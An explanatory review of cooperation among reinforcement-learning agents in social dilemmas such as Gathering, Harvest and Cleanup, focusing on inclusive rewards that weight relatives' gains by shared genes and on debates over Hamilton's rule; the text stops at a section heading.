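# Emergent cooperation in multi-agent reinforcement learning: rewards that include others' outcomes, and autocurricula

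## Why do self-interested learning agents fail in social dilemmas?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn this way in one environment, so each affects what the others experience. When each program has its own score, they can face a social dilemma, in which each gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if all do so. For example, if fishing boat owners all catch as much as they can this year, they will have little to catch next year, but each owner can know this and still gain from catching more. Programs that learn only from their own scores often end up in the outcome that is bad for everyone.

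One possible remedy, borrowed from biology, is to add relatives' rewards to an agent's own. Animals often help their relatives, and the theory of inclusive fitness explains this by counting an animal's effect on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely related they are, as well as its effect on its own. Other researchers hope that cooperation can emerge with less design from an autocurriculum, in which learners that compete and cooperate keep creating new problems for one another. Both ideas need a baseline, which is the behaviour of learners that count only their own rewards.

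### Agents, rewards and Markov games

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, or into a probability for each action. After every step the environment returns a reward, and the agent tries to maximise a discounted sum of all the rewards to come, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a common setting in this work, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1 per cent, so the agent gives little weight to damage that arrives late.

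In a Markov game, several agents share a changing environment. At each step, every agent picks an action, and these actions, together with chance, determine the next state. Each agent then receives a reward from its own reward function. Usually an agent sees only part of the state, such as a window of grid squares around itself. The agents' reward functions may coincide, as in a team, oppose one another, as in chess, or fall somewhere in between, as in social dilemmas.

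The simplest way to train agents in a Markov game is to let each one learn as if it were alone. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) does this with Q-learning. Each agent keeps an estimate, Q, of the discounted future reward from taking a given action on a given observation. After acting, it moves the estimate slightly towards the reward it just received plus γ times the best estimate for its next observation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally acts at random to explore. An agent trained this way is called an independent learner. Other agents affect its estimates only through its observations and rewards, so it treats changes in their behaviour as changes in its environment.

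### How learning leads to defection

In the benefit-cost form of the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each decide whether to help the other. Helping lowers the helper's reward by c and raises the partner's by b, with b greater than c. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent's reward is as follows.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| Agent defects | b = 3 | 0 |

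Defecting pays exactly 1 more in either column. The pair, however, earns 4 points between them if both help, 2 if one does and 0 if neither does. (The prisoner's dilemma that Leibo and colleagues print, with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, is this same game with one point added to every outcome.)

Suppose an independent learner plays the game repeatedly, with no memory of earlier rounds, against a partner that cooperates with probability p. Its estimated value for cooperating approaches 3p − 1, and its estimate for defecting approaches 3p. Future rewards add the same amount to both, so they don't affect the comparison. At the start both players act at random, so p is 0.5 and the two estimates approach 0.5 and 1.5. The learner begins to favour defection, its partner does too for the same reason, and p falls. Eventually both players choose at random on a tenth of their moves and defect on the rest,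 so p is 0.05 and the estimates are −0.85 and 0.15. The estimate for defecting has fallen by nine tenths, but it is still one point higher than the estimate for cooperating.

A learner that adjusts its probability of cooperating, q, by following the slope of its expected reward does no better, because that reward, 3p − q, falls as q rises for any p.

The 3 points that a defection takes from the partner appear only in the partner's reward, so they never enter the learner's update. If the partner responds by cooperating less, the learner's own reward falls, but this lowers both estimates equally, so the learner can't connect the loss to its earlier choice. This argument depends on the learners having no memory. Learners that can respond to past moves sometimes do settle on cooperation, depending on their learning parameters in work surveyed by *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in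 the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) and on the starting population in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026).

### From single moves to courses of behaviour

The prisoner's dilemma is a matrix game, so the whole interaction fits in a table, and "cooperate" is a move that any player can make at once. Keeping an irrigation canal clear, by contrast, takes many actions over a long time. People can do more or less of it, they have to know how to do it, and they see some of what their neighbours are doing while they decide. Leibo and colleagues proposed the sequential social dilemma to capture these features. In this model, cooperating and defecting are properties of whole policies, and an agent has to learn how to carry out a strategy while it learns which strategy earns more reward.

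Their test for whether a Markov game is a social dilemma reduces the game to a payoff table. The researcher picks a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting ones, plays them against each other, and averages the returns. This gives four numbers: R when both cooperate, P when both defect, S for cooperating with a defector, and T for defecting against a cooperator. The game is a social dilemma if R exceeds both P and S, 2R exceeds T + S, and there is a motive to defect. The motive can be greed (T > R, so exploiting a cooperator beats cooperating with it) or fear (P > S, so mutual defection beats being exploited). The game with b = 3 and c = 1 has both. The procedure requires some judgement, because cooperativeness comes in degrees and the researcher has to choose which policies count as cooperative or defecting.

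Leibo and colleagues built two such games for pairs of agents. In Gathering, the agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and a collected apple reappears after a set delay. Each agent can also fire a beam. Two hits remove the rival for a set number of steps, which gives the shooter no points but leaves it alone with the apples. The researchers varied how long apples took to reappear, and so how scarce they were, as well as how long a removal lasted. They trained agents for 40 million steps under each combination and measured defection by how often agents used the beam. Agents became aggressive when apples were scarce or removals were long, and were more peaceful when apples were plentiful. Most of the settings that qualified as social dilemmas had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

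In Wolfpack, two wolf agents hunt a moving prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a capture radius gets a reward, which is larger for a joint capture than for a lone one. A larger group bonus or a wider radius led to more joint captures. Some wolves learned to meet first and hunt together, while others learned to find the prey and wait for their partner. Depending on the settings, the payoffs matched a prisoner's dilemma or one of two milder dilemmas, in which only greed or only fear motivates defection.

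The most informative experiment varied the size of the agents' neural networks. Larger networks made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. The proposed explanation is that extra capacity helps agents learn the harder behaviour. In Gathering this is defection, because aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In Wolfpack it is cooperation, because coordinating a hunt is harder than hunting alone. A payoff table cannot show this difference in difficulty, because both games can reduce to the same table. The comparison covers only two network sizes and the explanation came after the result, so it is better evidence that difficulty of learning matters than of how much it matters.

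Agents with a higher discount factor, meaning they put more weight on future rewards, defected more in both games. In Gathering, the reward for shooting a rival comes later, so agents that value the future more have more reason to shoot.

### The rules of Cleanup and Harvest

Much of the later evidence comes from two grid-world games for larger groups, Harvest and Cleanup. Harvest began as the commons game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). The versions described below are from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018).

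Five agents move around a grid for 1,000 steps, each seeing a 15-by-15 window. An agent gets 1 point for each apple it eats. Any agent can also hit another with a fining beam, which takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target.

In Harvest, an eaten apple grows back only if other apples remain close by. The chance of regrowth per step is 0.05 with three or more apples within two squares, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. An empty spot in a dense patch therefore refills after 20 steps on average, and a spot with only one apple nearby after 200. A patch stripped bare stays bare until the episode ends, so agents cooperate by leaving some apples uneaten.

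In Cleanup, apples grow in a field away from a river, where waste builds up until it covers 40 per cent of the water. Apples appear more slowly as waste increases, and stop appearing at 40 per cent. Each episode starts at that limit, so no agent can eat until one of them uses a second beam to remove waste. Cleaning earns no reward and takes an agent away from the apples. Agents in Cleanup must therefore contribute to a public good, whereas in Harvest they must avoid depleting a shared resource.

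Papers use different versions, so their scores are rarely directly comparable. Perolat and colleagues removed tagged agents for 25 steps instead of fining them, and the versions in Melting Pot, a widely used suite of test games, have seven players.

In the Harvest game, selfish learners overharvest because each agent keeps the whole of every apple it eats but bears only its share of the lost regrowth. This is easiest to see when the group grows, because each agent's share of the loss shrinks. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents on their own rewards in the Melting Pot version of Harvest, starting with one player and adding others up to seven. With two to four players, the agents in all five training runs kept the apples growing back. With five to seven, they ate everything early and their total harvest collapsed.

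In Cleanup, selfish learners probably fail partly because they don't discover that cleaning works, and not only because they free-ride. They scored 0 in *SocialJax*, a recent reimplementation by Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025). In an open-field Harvest, selfish learners scored 67, against 420 for agents with a common reward. Willis and colleagues point out that an agent in Cleanup may have to clean for many steps in a row before a single apple grows, and that under the default settings waste accumulates faster than one agent can remove it. When they gave selfish agents cleaning and harvesting skills in advance and slowed the waste for small groups, the agents' reward did not collapse as the group grew, although they may still have cleaned too little.

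The motives for defecting also differ between games. Guo and colleagues measured what one agent earns by cooperating or defecting for each number of cooperators among the others. In Cleanup, the motive was greed. Apples grew only when at least three agents cleaned, and once enough were cleaning, another agent earned more by picking apples. In open-field Harvest, the motive was fear. An agent did best to hold back if all the others did, but a single defector could ruin patches for everyone by eating the last apples.

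### Measuring cooperation

The usual first measure is total return, the sum of all agents' rewards over an episode. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality:

E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

where Rᵢ is agent i's return and N the number of agents. Five equal returns give 1. If two agents clean all day and earn nothing while three share the apples evenly, E is 0.6. Sustainability is the average time step at which rewards arrive. In a 1,000-step game of Harvest, steady eating gives about 500, and a value near 100 means that the apples went in an early rush. The measure has little meaning in Cleanup, as Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, note.

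A high total return does not by itself show cooperation, as an experiment by Perolat and colleagues illustrates. At the start of training, their agents moved at random and ate whatever apples they bumped into. Their total return was close to the highest they would ever reach, because they were too bad at harvesting to exhaust the apples. After about 900 episodes they had become good at it, the apples ran out halfway through each episode, and the total fell to less than half of what random movement had produced. From about episode 1,500 the total recovered and slightly passed its original level, and sustainability rose with it. This happened mainly because the agents had learned to tag one another out of the game, which left fewer of them harvesting at any moment, rather than because they showed restraint. When the tagging beam was removed, the agents' final behaviour was much less sustainable.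 In another run, only one of twelve agents could tag. It drove the others out of a territory and harvested sustainably inside it, while they exhausted most of the remaining map.

Return and sustainability together can still mislead, so researchers also count waste cleaned, apples left standing and tags fired. These counts can mislead too. Guo and colleagues found that strongly altruistic agents in Harvest sometimes left apples for others that nobody then ate, which raises the count of standing apples but lowers the return. Hughes and colleagues had groups that preserved the apples but lost huge amounts of reward to fines. In Cleanup, the total can look healthy while a few agents do all the work. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) have since reported the same pattern for language-model agents in *OpenSocialJax*.

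### What "emergent" means

Papers in this field call almost any learned social behaviour "emergent", but they use the word for claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that nobody scripted the behaviour. Perolat and colleagues use the word in this sense when they contrast their agents with earlier models, in which researchers wrote strategies such as tit-for-tat (copy the partner's last move) by hand. In this sense, everything a reinforcement learner does is emergent, including simple behaviour such as eating apples.

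Some behaviours in social dilemmas earn no reward themselves. Tagging another player in Gathering and cleaning the river both lead to reward only through the apples that follow.

In the strongest sense of "emergent", the designer did not expect the behaviour. Aggression under scarcity does not qualify, because Leibo and colleagues set out to test for it. The recovery through tagging in the commons game fits better, since the researchers say they did not assume it, though they had put the beam in the game. Readers can seldom check what a designer expected. They can more easily establish whether the behaviour is rewarded, which matters most once designers start rewarding agents for what happens to others. An agent that receives part of its partner's reward may learn to help without being scripted to, but its designer has still rewarded the result.

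## What changes when an agent is also rewarded for its relatives' gains?

In a prisoner's dilemma where helping gives the partner 3 points (b = 3) and takes 1 point from the helper (c = 1), a selfish learner defects because the partner's gain isn't part of its own reward. If the designer adds a fraction h of the partner's reward to the learner's, helping still loses the learner 1 point but also earns it 3h, so it does better by helping whenever h is above one third.

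The designer could base h on anything. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) drew on evolutionary biology and set h to the share of genes that two agents have in common. This approach goes back to two 2022 workshop papers, *Toward Evolutionary Autocurricula* and *Inclusive Rewards as a First Step Towards Evolutionary Multi-Agent Autocurricula*.

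### Hamilton's rule

Natural selection would seem to remove any animal that has fewer offspring so that another can have more, yet workers in insect colonies behave this way. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how such behaviour can spread. If the animal that receives the help is a relative, it may carry the same gene for helping, and the gene can become more common even though each helper loses by it. His rule is that selection favours helping when

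rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness is 1 for identical twins, 1/2 for full siblings and 0 for two random members of the population.

The rule follows from working out who meets whom. Take a large population of pairs that play the benefit-cost game, where each animal inherits either cooperation or defection and the payoffs are offspring. A cooperator always pays c, and it receives b if its partner also cooperates. Cooperators therefore average b × P(C|C) − c, where P(C|C) is the probability that a cooperator's partner is a cooperator. Defectors average b × P(C|D), where P(C|D) is the probability that a defector's partner is a cooperator. Cooperators have more offspring when

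b [P(C|C) − P(C|D)] > c

Van Veelen, Allen and colleagues (2016), in *Inclusive Fitness*, define relatedness as the difference in the brackets, which turns this inequality into Hamilton's rule.

They illustrate the definition with simplified inheritance, in which parents pair at random and each offspring copies one parent's type. If half the population cooperates, 37.5 per cent of sibling pairs are two cooperators, 37.5 per cent are two defectors and 25 per cent are mixed. A cooperator then has a cooperating sibling 75 per cent of the time, and a defector has one 25 per cent of the time, so r is 0.75 − 0.25 = 1/2. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators average 1.25 extra offspring and defectors average 0.75.

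This calculation doesn't require an animal to value its sibling's offspring. Cooperation spreads because cooperators meet other cooperators more often than defectors do. But Hamilton also showed how to do the calculation from a single animal's point of view, using its inclusive fitness. This is the number of offspring it would have had if others had neither helped nor harmed it, plus the effect of its behaviour on its own offspring, plus its effect on each relative's offspring multiplied by r. Biologists who study behaviour commonly treat animals as if they were trying to maximise inclusive fitness. The idea is easy to apply to reinforcement learners because they actually do adjust their behaviour to raise a number.

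### The inclusive reward

In the framework of Rosseau and colleagues, each agent i has a genotype gᵢ, a list of n genes. Every position in the list holds an integer that stands for one variant of that gene. The relatedness of two agents is the share of positions at which their variants match:

h(gᵢ, gⱼ) = (1/n) Σₖ δ(gᵢᵏ, gⱼᵏ)

Here δ is 1 if the two agents have the same variant at position k, and 0 if they don't. Agents with genotypes [1, 1, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 1, 0] match at three positions out of four, so h is 3/4. If uᵢ is agent i's own reward, its inclusive reward is

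uᵢ* = uᵢ + Σⱼ h(gᵢ, gⱼ) uⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other agents. In the benefit-cost game between two agents, this gives the following rewards.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | (1 + h)(b − c) | hb − c |
| Agent defects | b − hc | 0 |

If the partner cooperates, the agent gains (1 + h)(b − c) − (b − hc) by cooperating rather than defecting, which simplifies to hb − c. The gain is the same if the partner defects. So whatever the partner does, cooperating is better if hb > c and defecting is better if hb < c. This is Hamilton's rule with h in place of r.

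With b = 3, c = 1 and h = 3/4, each agent gets 3.5 from mutual cooperation but only 2.25 from exploiting a cooperator. Game theorists call this a harmony game, because the outcome that is best for both agents is now also in each agent's own interest. Biologists had already described the same change of game, for example in *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions*.

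When rewards depend on shared genes rather than one fixed weight for everybody, an agent can cooperate with two others that defect against each other. Suppose agent A has the genotype [1, 1, 1, 1, 1], B has [0, 0, 1, 1, 1] and C has [1, 1, 0, 0, 1]. A shares 60 per cent of its genes with each of the others, but B and C share only 20 per cent. If b is twice c, cooperation is the better choice when two agents share more than half their genes, so A cooperates with both B and C, while they defect against each other. This pattern could not occur in most earlier work on learners that compete and cooperate, because agents either belonged to the same team or they didn't. Rosseau and colleagues speculate that an agent in A's position might learn to mediate between the others or to side with one of them, but their experiments don't give it the means to do either.

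The inclusive reward differs from inclusive fitness because it gives an agent h times everything its relative earns, including what the relative would have earned anyway. Levin and Grafen (2021), in *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, criticise biologists who use a formula of this form, because Hamilton counted only the effects that an individual causes. For a learner that maximises only its immediate reward, the difference does not bias the choice between actions. What the partner would have earned anyway is the same whether the agent cooperates or defects, so it raises the estimated values of both actions equally, though it adds some noise.

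Adding up inclusive rewards overstates how well a group has done, because it counts the same points more than once. Two clones that cooperate in the game above each get an inclusive reward of 4, for a total of 8, although they have earned only 4 points between them. Researchers should therefore calculate total return from the agents' individual rewards.

### When the payoffs don't add up

The benefit-cost game has a single threshold, hb = c, because helping has the same cost and the same benefit whatever the partner does. Many prisoner's dilemmas lack this property. In a common textbook version, a defector facing a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0, two cooperators get 3 each, and two defectors get 1 each. The inclusive rewards are as follows, with the values for h = 1/2 in brackets.

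| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 + 3h (4.5) | 5h (2.5) |
| Agent defects | 5 (5) | 1 + h (1.5) |

Cooperating with a cooperator is better than defecting only if 3 + 3h > 5, so h has to be above 2/3. Cooperating with a defector is better if 5h > 1 + h, so h only has to be above 1/4. Between 1/4 and 2/3, an agent's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other agent does. Two agents related to this degree can end up with one cooperating and the other defecting, and neither can raise its inclusive reward by changing its behaviour alone. Together they earn 5 points, while mutual cooperation would have earned them 6.

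The threshold in each column is the payoff an agent gives up by cooperating, divided by the payoff its partner gains. The agent gives up 2 to bring a cooperator 3, but only 1 to bring a defector 4. Van Veelen and colleagues use the term "equal gains from switching" for games in which these amounts don't depend on what the partner does. If R, P, T and S are the payoffs for mutual cooperation, mutual defection, exploiting and being exploited, the condition is R + P = T + S. The textbook version doesn't meet this condition, since 3 + 1 is less than 5 + 0.

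Natural selection gives a different result from learning in this game, even if we set r equal to h. Van Veelen and colleagues' condition for cooperators to have more offspring than defectors implies that cooperation spreads here when r > (1 + p)/(3 + p), where p is the share of cooperators in the population. Cooperators can spread when they are rare if r is above 1/3, and can take over completely if r is above 1/2. At a relatedness of 0.6, selection would produce a population of cooperators, but an agent with an inclusive reward would still gain slightly by defecting against a cooperator (a reward of 5 instead of 4.8).

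The mismatch arises because relatedness has two effects in biology. It determines how much a relative's offspring count, and it also makes relatives behave alike, so an animal with a new gene for cooperating will often meet others with the same gene. In the learning framework, relatedness only determines how much a relative's reward counts. Each agent learns its own behaviour, so sharing genes with another agent doesn't make it act the same way. When payoffs are additive, the biological and learning frameworks lead to the same rule, so the mismatch doesn't appear.

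Levin and Grafen describe conditions under which the mismatch goes away. If animals can sometimes cooperate and sometimes defect, a mutant that cooperates slightly more often than the rest will seldom do its extra cooperating on the same occasion as its relative, so the tendency of relatives to act alike hardly matters. Selection in the textbook game then does have thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3. Between them, animals come to cooperate with probability (4r − 1)/(1 + r), which is two thirds for siblings. Two learners with h = 1/2 would also have no reason to change at this rate. How well the inclusive reward imitates evolution in games like this one therefore depends on whether individuals in the population can differ slightly in how often they cooperate.

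An inclusive reward removes the temptation to free-ride on relatives, but a group can still fail to cooperate when several members must act together before anyone benefits. Van Veelen and colleagues describe a band of three musicians that sounds good only if all three have rehearsed. Each player gains 2 from a good concert and loses 1 by rehearsing. If either of the others hasn't rehearsed, a player who rehearses loses 1 and nobody gains anything, so it has no reason to start even if it weights the others' rewards as heavily as its own (h = 1). A group of clones could therefore remain stuck without rehearsing. Something similar may happen in Cleanup, where Guo and colleagues found that apples grew only if at least three agents cleaned, so learners have to discover together that cleaning works.

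### The argument over how general the rule is

Biologists have disagreed for decades about whether Hamilton's rule covers cases like these. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) cites one side's claim that the rule almost never applies and the other's claim that it is as general as the theory of natural selection itself. Both claims can be right because the two sides define b and c differently.

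One way to define the costs and benefits in Hamilton's rule is to compare the outcome of an animal's action with what would have happened if it had done the opposite. This definition gives the costs of 1 and 2 in the textbook game. In 2016, van Veelen and colleagues showed that, under this definition, Hamilton's rule can predict the wrong direction of selection unless the game has equal gains from switching.

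The alternative is to fit a straight line to data on the whole population. The researcher predicts each animal's number of offspring from its own genes for cooperation and its partner's, and takes the two slopes as −c and b. With these values, the rule always gives the correct direction of selection, in any game. But the values change as the population does. For siblings in the textbook game, the fitted cost is about 1.33 when cooperators are rare and 1.67 when nearly everyone cooperates, while the fitted benefit falls from 3.67 to 3.33. In *Evolutionary Biology*, a commentary on van Veelen's 2025 paper, Allen adds that the researcher must already know how the population changed to fit the line, so the method makes no new predictions.

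Van Veelen's own proposal is to let the rule have more terms, so that the costs and benefits can stay fixed. For the textbook game, one extra term is enough. Start from the payoff for mutual defection, which is 1. Cooperating costs 1, having a cooperative partner brings 4, and if both cooperate there is a further loss of 1. Selection then favours cooperation when

4r − [r + (1 − r)p] > 1

The expression in brackets is the probability that a cooperator's partner also cooperates, which is how often the extra loss occurs. Rearranging the inequality gives the earlier threshold of (1 + p)/(3 + p). The biologist David Queller proposed a rule with such a term in 1985, and van Veelen extends it to any number of further terms. If the extra loss is zero, the rule reduces to Hamilton's.

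The central argument for this approach is that a rule isn't useful just because it gets the direction of selection right. Van Veelen shows that even the rule for traits with no social effects, which has no b, always gets the direction right if a researcher fits its one coefficient to the data. Biologists reject that rule for social behaviour because its coefficient mixes the behaviour's effect on the animal with the benefits the animal receives from relatives. By the same reasoning, he says, they should reject a two-coefficient rule when the effects of two cooperators interact.

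In the University of Amsterdam's *The science of sacrifice* (2025), van Veelen says that his result closes the debate. It explains why each side could keep producing correct results without persuading the other, but it probably won't satisfy everyone. Levin and Grafen defend inclusive fitness mainly as a description of what animals appear designed to maximise, and a longer inequality about changes in gene frequency doesn't replace that. Allen also points out that van Veelen's method, like the straight-line version, describes the outcome of selection but doesn't predict it.

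The dispute is easier to settle for artificial agents. The designer sets the payoffs, so nobody has to estimate the costs and benefits from data, and anyone can check whether the game has equal gains from switching. Rosseau and colleagues use the benefit-cost game in all their experiments, and it has equal gains from switching.

### An experiment in which agents recognise their partners

The first of the two experiments had 64 agents, one for each possible combination of six genes with two variants each. At every time step, each agent played one prisoner's dilemma against every agent in the population, including itself. The researchers fixed the cost c at 1 and varied b.

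Agents could recognise their partners, but they could not see anyone's genes and had no memory of what a partner had done before. Each kept a table with two entries per partner, one for cooperating and one for defecting. After each game, the agent updated the entry for the action it had taken:

Q(partner, action) ← Q(partner, action) + α [u* − Q(partner, action)]

where u* is the inclusive reward from that game and α is a small learning rate. This is Q-learning with a discount factor of 0, so the term for future rewards drops out. The agents explored at random less and less often as training went on.

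By the end, how often agents cooperated depended on how many genes they shared with their partner. Cooperation set in where h exceeded c/b, for all three reported values of c/b. With a ratio of 0.4, for example, the rule is to help the 42 of 64 agents who share at least three of the six genes. The result was the same whether populations started with all cooperators, all defectors or a mixture. Agents trained on their individual rewards alone always defected.

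This result matches Hamilton's rule, as Rosseau and colleagues say, but the match was almost certain before the experiment. Each agent has separate table entries for each partner and the discount factor is 0, so what it learns about one partner doesn't affect how it treats the others. The network of 64 agents is therefore equivalent to 2,016 separate pairs, plus each agent's game against itself. Within each pair, an agent gains hb − c by cooperating, whatever its partner does. A learning algorithm that can identify which of two actions yields the higher average reward will reproduce Hamilton's rule, because the designers included relatedness in the reward. This also explains why the starting population made no difference.

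The experiment therefore tests how well the agents learn. A partner's changing behaviour adds noise to the rewards, and an agent that stopped exploring too soon could get stuck on the wrong action, but this didn't happen. Each agent also learned which of the 63 others were worth helping without seeing any genes, although this was possible only because the program that calculated the rewards used the genes. An animal gets no such signal after each encounter and has to rely on cues such as smell or having grown up in the same nest.

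The test is also fairly coarse. With six genes, relatedness can take only seven values, so any ratio c/b between 1/3 and 1/2 leads to the same behaviour.

### An experiment in which they don't

Animals that can't recognise their kin may still help them more often than strangers if relatives stay near one another, which biologists call limited dispersal. To model this, Rosseau and colleagues placed 64 agents in eight communities of eight. Genotypes now had three genes with two variants each, giving eight possible combinations, and all members of a community shared the same genotype. Agents played only against those they were linked to, and could not tell these partners apart. Each agent had one entry for cooperating and one for defecting, so it treated all its neighbours alike.

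The researchers drew the links at random, with probability p_in for two agents in the same community and p_out for two agents in different communities. The ratio η = p_out/p_in measures dispersal. At η = 1, community makes no difference to who meets whom, and at lower values agents mostly meet their own kind. An agent has seven possible neighbours in its own community and 56 outside it, and the researchers kept the average number of neighbours at nine:

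9 = 7 p_in + 56 p_out = (7 + 56η) p_in

They did this because the number of neighbours can itself strongly affect cooperation in networks. Without the adjustment, changing η would also have changed the number of neighbours.

Relatedness to an agent's own community is 1. Of the seven other genotypes, three match it at two genes out of three, another three match it at one, and the last matches it at none, so outsiders share 3/7 of its genes on average. Putting these numbers together gives the average relatedness of a neighbour:

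average h = (7 + 24η)/(7 + 56η)

An agent must treat all its neighbours alike and the payoffs are additive, so it gains by cooperating when b/c exceeds 1 divided by this average.

| Dispersal η | Neighbours from own community | Neighbours from outside | Average relatedness | b/c needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 4 | 0.75 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.49 | 2.03 |

These are averages for the population. Because the links are random, some agents have more relatives as neighbours than others. At η = 0.1, an agent has on average about four neighbours from outside its community, regardless of how many it has from inside. An agent with seven neighbours from inside would need a b/c of about 1.26 to cooperate, and one with only three would need about 1.48. The share of cooperators should therefore rise gradually with b/c instead of jumping from none to all.

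Rosseau and colleagues ran the experiment at three levels of dispersal and a range of b/c values, and measured the share of cooperators once learning had settled. Cooperation was more common when dispersal was low and when b/c was high, as the calculation predicts. It was also more common with the inclusive reward than with individual rewards.

Some agents cooperated even with individual rewards, although defecting always earns 1 point more in a single game. They probably hadn't finished learning. An agent with one pair of entries for all its neighbours gets rewards that vary by b depending on whom it has just played, while the difference it has to detect is only c. If it happens to cooperate while its neighbours are cooperative, and then mostly stops exploring, its estimate for cooperation can stay too high. Agents in the first experiment had separate entries for each partner, which may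 be why the selfish ones there all learned to defect. Whatever the cause, some of the cooperation under the inclusive reward may not be due to relatedness either, so the gap between the two conditions is a better measure of relatedness's effect than the level of cooperation in one of them.

The experiment also leaves out competition between relatives, the main difficulty with limited dispersal in biology. Relatives that stay close help one another, but they also compete for the same food and nesting places. If an animal helps its neighbour have more young, these may crowd out the young of other relatives nearby. Van Veelen and colleagues explain that helping can evolve only if animals are more closely related to those they help than to those they compete with, and that in some models the effects of helping and competition cancel out completely.

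In the network experiment, agents don't compete. They don't die, reproduce or replace one another, and one neighbour's gain is never another's loss. The result therefore confirms that higher average relatedness makes learners more cooperative, which is the part of the theory that biologists don't dispute. Rosseau and colleagues have also proposed rewards for worlds with births and deaths, where such competition could arise.

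### Genes shared by chance

At full dispersal, agents in the second experiment meet regardless of community, and the inclusive reward still favours cooperation once b is a little more than twice c. In biology this should not happen, because r is 0 when animals meet at random, and no benefit is then large enough to make costly helping spread.

The difference comes from how the two fields measure relatedness. *Kin selection and relatedness*, an encyclopedia entry, defines it as the degree to which individuals share alleles, or gene variants, beyond what is expected by chance. Rosseau and colleagues count all sharing, including what occurs by chance. When every gene has two equally common variants, two unrelated agents match at half their genes on average, so their h is about 1/2.

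The share h can be adjusted by subtracting the population average and rescaling so that clones still have a relatedness of 1. If the average is 1/2, the adjusted value is 2h − 1. The table below shows this adjustment for the six-gene experiment.

| Genes shared | Number of agents | h | b/c needed with h | Adjusted relatedness | b/c needed with adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | never enough | −1 | never enough |
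| 1 | 6 | 0.17 | 6 | −0.67 | never enough |
| 2 | 15 | 0.33 | 3 | −0.33 | never enough |
| 3 | 20 | 0.50 | 2 | 0 | never enough |
| 4 | 15 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1 (itself) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the adjusted measure, an agent would never help 42 of the 64 agents, however large the benefit. In the second experiment, the average relatedness of a neighbour would fall from 0.75 to 0.49 at η = 0.1, and from 0.49 to roughly zero at η = 1. Cooperation would then need a b/c of about 2 at low dispersal and would never be worthwhile at full dispersal, as biologists would expect.

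The unadjusted measure also depends on how many variants the designer gives each gene, which is an arbitrary choice. With ten equally common variants instead of two, and the same family ties, strangers would match at a tenth of their genes, and b would have to exceed ten times c for helping them to be worthwhile.

A designer who mainly wants agents to cooperate may still prefer the unadjusted share, because it is never negative and so an agent never gains from another agent's loss. The adjusted measure gives a negative weight to every agent with below-average similarity. In the version of Harvest with fines, the shooter loses 1 point per shot and the target loses 50, so an agent that put a weight of −0.33 on the target's reward would gain about 16 points from every shot.

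## What do agents learn when reward counts surviving relatives?

In a prisoner's dilemma, the designer sets how much an agent loses by helping and how much its partner gains. Animals have no such payoff table; they eat, fight, have young and die, and an action may affect their relatives only much later. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) built simulated worlds that work this way and rewarded each agent for how many of its relatives were alive.

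Abrantes and colleagues wanted to avoid simulating two slow processes at once. In nature, evolution gradually changes what animals find pleasant or painful, and each animal then learns from those feelings during its life. Simulating both would require many lifetimes of learning to test each candidate reward function. The researchers instead wrote a reward that already matches evolutionary success, which was possible because the program, unlike an animal, can count every copy of a gene in the world.

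### A reward that continues after death

Abrantes and colleagues measure kinship by h, the share of matching genes. Let Kₜ be the sum of an agent's relatedness to everyone alive at step t, including itself:

Kₜ = Σⱼ h(gᵢ, gⱼ)

An agent with two identical relatives and three half-related ones has K = 1 + 2 + 1.5 = 4.5. It receives K at every step it survives. If it is dead by step T, it gets a final reward for the relatives who outlive it:

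K_T + γK_{T+1} + γ²K_{T+2} + …

where γ is the discount factor. Adding this to the rewards from the agent's lifetime, with the usual discounting, gives K₁ + γK₂ + γ²K₃ + … without end. The agent's total therefore has the same form whether it lives or dies. Its death removes only its own 1 point per step.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and an old agent has five steps left to live. Those steps add 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or about 4.1, to its total. Suppose also that a young relative will starve at once unless the old agent dies now, in which case the relative will live for 20 steps. Dying would then add about 8.8 times h to the old agent's total, so it is the better choice for any h above 0.47. This is Hamilton's rule with a cost of 4.1 and a benefit of 8.8, but both numbers follow from how long the agents would live instead of being set by the designer.

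Without the final reward, the old agent would lose the points from all its relatives when it died, so it would have a strong reason to stay alive at their expense.

### Estimating the final reward

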